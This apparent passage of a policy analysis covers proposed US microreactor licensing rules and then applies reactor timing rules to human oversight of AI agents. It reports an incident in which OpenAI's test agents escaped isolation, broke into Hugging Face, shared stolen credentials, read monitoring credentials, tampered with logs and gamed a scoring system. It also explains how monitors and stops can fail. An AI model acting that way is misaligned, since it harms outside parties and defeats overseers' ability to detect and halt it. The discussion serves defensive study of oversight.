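The design must also have six attributes concerning control of the chain reaction, heat removal, retention of radioactive material, shielding, routine releases and security. For example, the reactor's power must fall naturally as its temperature rises, and passive systems must be able to remove decay heat after a power failure or an earthquake.

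An applicant can calculate the dose from a maximum hypothetical accident, assuming a severe release regardless of its likelihood. Alternatively, the applicant can use a maximum credible accident, which excludes physically unrealistic or excessively conservative assumptions and can account for the reliability of the safety systems. NRC acknowledges that two identical reactors could have different site boundaries depending on the method. The hypothetical accident is the safer basis for a new design because it depends less on reliability figures not yet confirmed in service.

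The fuel limit provides a margin for accidents worse than those analysed. The NRC compared reactor designs and found that large conventional reactors start a fuel cycle with about 71 to 154 tonnes of heavy metal, and one large molten salt design with about 43 tonnes. None of the other designs had more than 9.3 tonnes. The limit therefore falls just above the designs the NRC wanted to include.

The fuel limit is partly meant to restrict decay heat, but fuel mass is an imperfect measure of it. Two reactors could each hold 9 tonnes of fuel, with one producing 50 megawatts of heat and the other 500. An hour after shutdown, when decay heat is about 1.3% of full power, the first would produce 0.65 megawatts and the second 6.5. Both would meet the limit, although the second would have ten times as much heat to remove. The NRC has asked whether a limit based on heating rate would be better, and this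 example suggests it would.

Eligible plants wouldn't have a defined emergency planning zone, the area around a conventional plant where authorities prepare to protect the public. Their owners would still need emergency plans and have to coordinate them with local responders.

A small reactor that meets the entry criteria may pose little danger to the public but still need its operators to act. The section headings published in the Federal Register (2026) list both generally licensed operators and "operator-dependent facilities", followed by sections on medical requirements and applications for operator licences. Part 57 therefore keeps a distinction much like the one in Part 53.

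### Remote and autonomous operation

The proposal distinguishes three arrangements:

- **Remote monitoring** means watching plant data from outside the site boundary, without performing any action needed to control the reactor.
- **Remote operation** means commanding and controlling the reactor from outside the site boundary.
- **Autonomous operation** means that the plant performs its operational and safety functions without human intervention, outside commands or input from an active control system, both normally and in accidents.

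A plant may use one of these arrangements without the others. For example, an autonomous reactor could have staff on site, and a remotely operated one might depend heavily on its operators. The definition of autonomy is also stricter than its everyday meaning. A reactor run by a computer that constantly adjusts its controls might not meet it, because the computer is an active control system.

A plant that relies on a remote operator to shut the reactor down immediately also relies on the communication link. The designer could have the reactor shut itself down whenever it loses contact, but then a remote town might lose power each time a storm damaged an antenna. If the plant can stay safe without operator action, it could instead keep running for a while until someone restored the link or reached the site.

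Part 57 could also let one licensed operator oversee a fleet of reactors, as Power Magazine reports. Whether this is safe depends mainly on what happens when several reactors need attention at once. Suppose one operator oversees ten reactors, and each needs half an hour of attention once a week, at random times. When one reactor needs attention, the chance that the operator is already dealing with another is only about 3%.

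A storm that disturbs all ten reactors is much more demanding, because the operator would not get to the last one for four and a half hours. If every reactor needed its half hour of work finished within an hour, the operator would be too late for eight of them. At plants that don't rely on operators for safety, the same delay might reduce electricity output or damage equipment, but it shouldn't endanger the public. An owner therefore needs to know whether the reactors rely on operators for safety before deciding how many one person can oversee.

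### The dispute over low-consequence reactors

Supporters of Part 57 argue mainly that an accident would have small consequences. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* describes the proposal as based on the idea that rules written for large power reactors may add cost and delay to some small ones without a matching safety benefit. It also cites decades of experience with university and research reactors.

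This argument is strong if the dose calculation is sound, because it doesn't depend on operators being reliable. If even a severe accident would give nobody outside the site more than 1 rem, a crew's mistakes can do only limited harm to the public. Experience with research reactors is less relevant to remote operation, since those reactors normally have operators on site.

State attorneys general argue that the technical basis is immature. No commercial microreactor is operating anywhere in the world, according to Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules for new era*. Designers can test fuel and cooling systems separately, but they have no service record for a fleet of unattended reactors to show how often links fail, how often someone has to visit and what mistakes maintenance workers make.

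This objection is stronger against a reactor that passes the dose test only because its designer expects new equipment to be very reliable than against a small reactor that passes under a hypothetical accident with pessimistic assumptions. It is also stronger against an owner who wants one person to run ten reactors from another state. The Breakthrough Institute itself says that the assumptions behind remote and autonomous operation will help determine whether the rule works.

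To deal with limited experience elsewhere in Part 57, the NRC has proposed that owners could start some construction work before receiving a permit only if an earlier reactor of the same design had been built under NRC oversight and put into operation. Under a similar condition for remote operation, the first plant of each design would run with operators on site, giving the NRC some evidence before later plants ran without them.

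## Whether the time rules carry over to the oversight of AI systems

Reactor rules don't let a designer count on people for a safety task they may not be able to finish in time. Companies face a similar problem when they use AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions by themselves, such as running code or sending payments, to complete a task someone has set. If a company argues that its agents are safe because people watch them, the reactor rules suggest asking whether those people could act soon enough.

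The argument for carrying the rules over has four steps:

1. An AI agent can complete some kinds of harm before anyone has worked out what it is doing.
2. Human oversight prevents a harm only if someone acts before the last effective moment.
3. A safety argument should therefore credit oversight against a particular harm only if the time available exceeds the time required by a reasonable margin.
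4. For faster harms, an automatic protection must stop the agent, leave its work in a safe state and keep it there for a grace period, until people can take over.

As at a reactor, people whose oversight earned no credit could still step in.

It is hard to dispute that oversight that comes too late prevents nothing. The argument is weaker in assuming that someone can calculate the time available and that stopping an agent leaves things in a safe state.

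### What researchers have borrowed from nuclear safety

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons researchers have drawn for AI from nuclear regulation. The lessons about domestic safety mostly concern risk management and institutions. Several researchers want a single external body to audit developers or respond to incidents, and others draw on nuclear liability law to address large-scale harm. Ortega suggests that developers decide in advance which events they must report. Wasil recommends "affirmative safety", under which developers must demonstrate that their activities keep certain risks below set thresholds, much as a reactor owner must prove that a plant is safe.

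*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) applies defence in depth to AI. It finds the general principles useful but warns that many specific nuclear measures don't suit AI, partly because reactors are hardware and AI systems are software.

None of these lessons sets a minimum time that people must have for their oversight to count. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) comes closest. It includes the question of whether people can check an AI system's output in a reasonable time, but it gives no figure and covers only AI used in the nuclear industry. Applying the time rules to AI agents in general is therefore an extrapolation from reactor licensing, not a proposal from this literature.

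### The terms applied to an AI agent

Most of the terms have a reasonable equivalent.

| Term | At a reactor | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | A pipe breaks | The agent misreads its task or exceeds its permissions |
| Indication | An alarm sounds in the control room | An alert reaches someone who can stop the agent |
| Diagnosis | The crew work out what has failed | A reviewer works out whether the activity is legitimate and how far it has spread |
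| Action | An operator opens a valve | The reviewer halts the agent and withdraws its access |
| Physical limit | Fuel damage begins | Money, data or control passes beyond recall |
| Last effective moment | The limit minus the time the equipment needs | The limit minus the time the halt takes to reach every copy of the agent |
| Grace period | The plant stays safe without action by personnel | Fixed limits and automatic stops prevent the harm without anyone acting |
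| Safe state | Shut down and cooled | Depends on the task |

Indication needs a strict definition. If a monitor writes a warning to a log on Saturday and nobody reads it until Monday, indication comes on Monday. The last effective moment doesn't move, so the delay shortens the time available.

### An agent that pays the wrong suppliers

In an invented example, a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. At minute 0 someone rearranges a spreadsheet, and the agent starts sending money to the wrong accounts. It makes 20 payments of $500 every minute, so the company loses $10,000 a minute. The company could absorb a loss of $100,000, which it reaches at minute 10.

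A monitor sends an alert at minute 4, after an AI agent has made 80 suspicious payments. The reviewer on duty needs 3 minutes to open the alert, 10 to understand it and 2 to withdraw the agent's access, and the withdrawal takes effect a minute later. To stop the payments in time, the reviewer must withdraw access by minute 9, which leaves 5 minutes for work that takes 15. The payments stop at minute 20, after a loss of $200,000.

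| Change | Alert | Last effective moment | Time available | Time required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Minute 4 | Minute 9 | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | Fails |
| The alert comes at once | Minute 0 | Minute 9 | 9 minutes | 15 minutes | Fails |
| The reviewer works twice as fast | Minute 4 | Minute 9 | 5 minutes | 7.5 minutes | Fails |
| The agent can make only 4 payments a minute | Minute 20 | Minute 49 | 29 minutes | 15 minutes | Passes with 14 minutes to spare |
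| The bank holds each payment for an hour | Minute 4 | Minute 59 | 55 minutes | 15 minutes | Passes with 40 minutes to spare |

An instant alert combined with a faster reviewer would succeed, but with only a minute and a half to spare. Limiting the payment rate works much better, even though the monitor then takes longer to count 80 payments, which delays the alert by 16 minutes. The hold works better still. In that row, the last effective moment is the latest time at which the reviewer can prevent all loss, because the first payment doesn't leave the bank until minute 60.

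The company could also have the bank block the agent automatically once it has paid $60,000 to new accounts, which would happen at minute 6. This would prevent the larger loss without anyone having to act. But the block would also stop the agent from paying genuine invoices. If late fees start after four hours, the grace period is four hours, and someone would have to fix the spreadsheet or pay the urgent invoices by hand within that time.

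### Late indication in the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during tests of how well OpenAI's models could hack. The dates below come from OpenAI's later technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity, but on-call staff advise that the test doesn't need to stop |
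| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to take an affected internal service offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 00:54 | Agents carry out the last large theft of Hugging Face data in the timeline |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which AI model was behind it |
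| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the intrusion to its own agents |

OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests after the alert on 19 July. The alert came 199 hours after the agents first obtained Hugging Face's internal data, a delay about 36 times as long. It also came six and a half days after the last large theft, so even an instant response would have been too late to protect Hugging Face.

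OpenAI (2026) said in its first public account, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The timeline only partly supports this, because the alert on 19 July concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face the next day, after the two companies compared stolen credentials.

An earlier alert would have helped much more than a faster response. If OpenAI had received one when the agents first reached the internet on 8 July, it would have had about 76 hours before they obtained any internal data from Hugging Face. A response as slow as the one on 19 July would still have left about 71 hours to spare.

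OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be true, but OpenAI made the assessment already knowing what had happened, so it is weaker evidence of whether the monitoring would catch a different kind of incident.

Misjudgement was a problem as well as late indication. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and the staff who investigated it correctly linked the activity to a test but didn't recognise how serious it was. As at Three Mile Island, people misjudged a warning, and more time alone might not have helped. Stopping the test in June might not have prevented the intrusion, since OpenAI intervened on 5 July and the agents found another way out after the tests resumed. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered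 an earlier response.

Because the response on 19 July was slow, the tests were still running two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, when agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. A reviewer who stopped the tests within an hour of the alert could have prevented this.

The right deadline also depends on which harm the reviewer is trying to prevent. On 11 July, the agents shared working Hugging Face credentials with one another 26 minutes after they first obtained internal data. The last large theft came about 44 hours after the first breach. A reviewer alerted at the moment of the breach who took half an hour to stop the agents would have been too late to keep them from sharing the credentials, but in time to prevent most of what followed.

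### Harms that nobody has listed

Reactor analysts calculate how long operators have to act in each accident on a set list. AI developers have no comparable list, and it would be hard to write one for an agent that can use a computer in almost any way a person can. OpenAI had intended to isolate its agents from the internet, but they escaped through previously unknown vulnerabilities. A list drawn up beforehand would probably have left out this escape.

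One answer is to limit what the agent can do instead of predicting everything that might go wrong. If the invoice agent can pay out no more than $2,000 a minute, the analyst can calculate the time available without knowing why it might pay the wrong people. The proposed US rules for microreactors similarly let an applicant assume a severe release regardless of its likelihood.

This works only if the limit holds. OpenAI's agents got past the controls that would have served as the limit in such an analysis. OpenAI concluded that no single control should be assumed fully robust, and that each security objective needs several independent controls. A safety argument should therefore give little credit to a limit that the agent might change. A cap that the bank enforces deserves more credit than one in the agent's own instructions.

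Making limits independent is also harder in software than it seems. Two limits that rely on the same login system can both fail if the agent gains control of that system, which is a common-cause failure.

### Agents that change the timing and the alarms

The decay heat from a 3,000-megawatt core follows a known curve that doesn't change from year to year, but an agent's speed depends on the model, the number of copies and what they learn from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours and then spent several days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. Those times may not apply to the next model, so a developer would have to repeat the analysis for each new one, much as a reactor owner must after installing a larger pump that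 empties a tank faster.

Delayed execution is the best reply to this objection. If a bank holds payments for an hour, reviewers have up to an hour to cancel each one, however quickly the agent works. The developer no longer has to predict the agent's speed but must still show that the alert will come during the hold.

Delay doesn't suit every task. An agent that defends a network against an attack may be useless if it has to wait an hour. Delay also does little to prevent harm that builds up through small actions, none of which looks suspicious. In the invoice example, if the monitor restarted its count each morning, an agent that sent 79 wrong payments a day would never trigger the monitor but would cost the company $39,500 a day.

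A more basic difference is that an agent can deliberately interfere with the alarm, whereas a broken pipe can only damage an instrument by accident. According to Greenblatt, the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their attempts to deceive the scoring system. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool.

This weakens the formula's assumption that the clock starts with an alarm. Developers can run monitors on separate systems that the agent can't reach. They can also treat silence from a monitor as a warning that automatically cuts off the agent's access. The agent would then gain less by silencing the monitor, though this wouldn't protect against a monitor that kept reporting false information.

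### Stopping agents in many places

A reactor trip shuts down one core, whereas a developer may have to stop many agents at once. According to Greenblatt, the OpenAI incident involved about 1,200 agents in separate test environments between 7 and 13 July.

OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. It reported on 23 July that everything using the model family mainly responsible had shut down, but later found another version of the model still in use and stopped it on 29 July, ten days after the first stop. The delay may have done no harm, because the remaining version was handling little traffic, but a developer who assumed that a halt takes one minute would have greatly underestimated the time needed.

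OpenAI is building tools that would let its staff halt tests across the company by type of agent, workload or task. The tools should shorten the action time considerably, but they can't retrieve data or credentials that agents have already sent elsewhere.

Large numbers of agents also add to the reviewers' workload. Suppose each of 1,200 agents causes one false alarm a week, and each alarm takes half an hour to investigate. That is 600 hours a week, enough to keep three to four reviewers busy around the clock. If the alarms came in bursts, many investigations would start late. The time required should then include the wait for a free reviewer, which tests of one reviewer and one agent would leave out.

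### Safe states and the cost of stopping

Engineers have an accepted safe state for a reactor, although a protection that is safe for one function can still harm another, as the isolation condenser valves did at Fukushima. For AI agents, the safe state varies with the task. An agent that drafts letters can stop at any time, but one that stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records to a new system might leave doctors without either version.

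Stopping an agent may also leave a hazard. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model regained administrator access by using material that earlier agents had left in a shared service. Reaching a safe state with an agent that has access to computer systems probably requires ending its run, withdrawing its credentials and removing what it has left.

The argument still holds without a universal safe state, but only for some uses. A developer could define a safe state for each use and test whether the agent's work can stop there. If no such state exists, the developer shouldn't credit an automatic stop. It could instead break the work into smaller steps that staff can reverse, or keep the agent off the task.

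Automatic stops have costs even when they work as designed. In the invoice example, suppose a stop costs the company $2,000 in disruption and prevents a $100,000 loss if the alert is genuine. Stopping on every alert is worthwhile if more than one alert in fifty is genuine. Below that rate, the stops would cost more than they saved, and staff would have good reason to switch the protection off.

Automatic protections can also obstruct the people dealing with an accident. When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion, it first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use an openly available model on its own computers instead. Developers therefore need to give responders a way around such protections that attackers and agents can't use.

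### Response times in EU law and at OpenAI

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the law's main provision on human oversight, requires providers, as adopted in 2024, to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too readily, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

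The article doesn't set a response time or require the provider to show that a person could press the stop button soon enough. A provider could use the time comparison to argue that its oversight is effective, and a regulator could ask for it. But unless the regulator took "effectively" to include timing, a provider could also satisfy the stop-button wording with a working button that no one could press in time.

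These duties don't apply yet. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Organisations that use high-risk systems will have to ensure that competent people oversee them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The invoice agent would probably fall outside the listed areas.

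OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident sets response times. OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts go to on-call staff at any hour. If those staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This has only the 30-minute figure in common with the UK reactor rule. A UK plant's automatic systems must protect it during those 30 minutes, whereas OpenAI's staff have that time to decide, and the agent may keep running meanwhile. If notification and diagnosis each took the full 30 minutes, the invoice agent would send out $600,000 in the hour before anyone stopped it.

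Still, under OpenAI's rule, uncertainty leads to a pause, which is a good feature that many human oversight arrangements lack. A reviewer who can't understand an alert doesn't have to prove that the agent is dangerous. If OpenAI had applied this rule on 27 June, the on-call staff would have had to show that the alert was false, rather than decide whether it was serious enough to justify a stop.

OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the on-call staff don't respond within a short time. That would be closer to nuclear practice because the protection would no longer depend on someone being awake. To set the waiting time properly, OpenAI would need to estimate how much harm an agent could do before the automatic stop. Thirty minutes could be acceptable for an agent with no outside access but far too long for one that had just obtained someone else's credentials.

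The plan covers OpenAI's own research and testing, and the notification time is only a goal. Hugging Face made a similar change after the intrusion, which took place over a weekend. It says a high-severity signal now alerts a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This addresses indication more directly than OpenAI's half-hour goal, but the statement doesn't specify how long the responder may take to act.

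### A machine-learning controller inside a reactor

Nuclear licensing and AI oversight overlap if a reactor designer trains a neural network to control part of the plant, for example by adjusting the coolant pumps. The network would do work that conventional automation or an operator might otherwise do, so it isn't obvious which rules should apply to it.

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC define automation as a system, such as a reactor trip, that performs a specific task according to rules written in advance. They define autonomy as the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. A neural network whose training has ended fits neither definition neatly. It may always give the same output for the same input, as automation does, but nobody wrote its rules, and its designers can't be sure what it will do in an unfamiliar situation.

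The IAEA's definition of a grace period refers to action by personnel, so a plant that relied on an AI controller could meet its literal wording. But the licensee would still need evidence to claim credit for the controller, as it does for a pump or a crew. The three regulators say that no current method can quantify the probability that an AI component will fail, and that testing alone can't give significant assurance for most AI systems.

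A designer could object that a neural network controller is much easier to test than a crew. The Oak Ridge exercises timed 24 teams, but a computer could run the controller through tens of thousands of simulated accidents. About 30,000 runs without a failure would give 95% confidence that the controller fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, the rate that NRC staff assumed for automatic controls in 1982.

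This is an advantage, but the result applies only to accidents like those in the simulator. Salem's simulator couldn't model the valve failure that mattered most, so repeating its trials 30,000 times wouldn't have helped. Identical controllers would also all make the same mistake, unlike different crews. The regulators warn of this kind of common-cause failure across several reactors. They also note that retraining or changing conditions can make earlier test results obsolete.

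Their paper sorts uses of AI into four regions by how autonomous the AI is and how serious its failure would be. In regions three and four, failure could significantly affect safety or security, and the two differ mainly in the time available to check the AI's output. In region three, people can check it before anyone acts on it, as when AI helps to design a safety system. In region four, they may not be able to check it within a reasonable time, as when AI controls or protects a reactor. There, either the AI must work properly or more robust equipment must limit the damage if it fails.

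This is close to the argument for AI agents in general, and it suggests how to treat the pump controller. Suppose the wrong pump speed could bring the reactor to a safety limit in two minutes, while the crew need 15 to notice and take over. The safety analysis should then give no credit for human oversight. If conventional equipment restricts the controller to a narrower range of speeds, the worst error might take 40 minutes to reach the limit. The crew would then have 25 minutes to spare if the alarm sounded at once, and the ordinary protection system could still trip the reactor. The safety analysis could rely on the restriction and the trip without crediting the controller. The controller, like the operators, should be banned from defeating a working safety system.

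The crew might come to need more than 15 minutes, however. Operators who watch a reliable controller for years may stop checking it closely, and the regulators warn that these operators could cease to be an effective backup. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) raises the related danger that AI will leave operating staff less skilled. Handover trials should therefore use crews who have supervised the controller for long periods, and owners should repeat the trials as those crews gain experience. The time required should also include finding out what the controller has recently done, because that may explain the state of the plant.

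The 2024 paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance. The NRC's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* shows that the agency was still preparing for safety reviews of AI when its staff held the workshop to discuss how well existing rules would apply. That question has become more pressing since Part 53 created its self-reliant category, because a designer might try to qualify by assigning a credited operator action to a neural network. The plant would then need no credited human action, but the public would be safer only if the network were more reliable than the operator it replaced.
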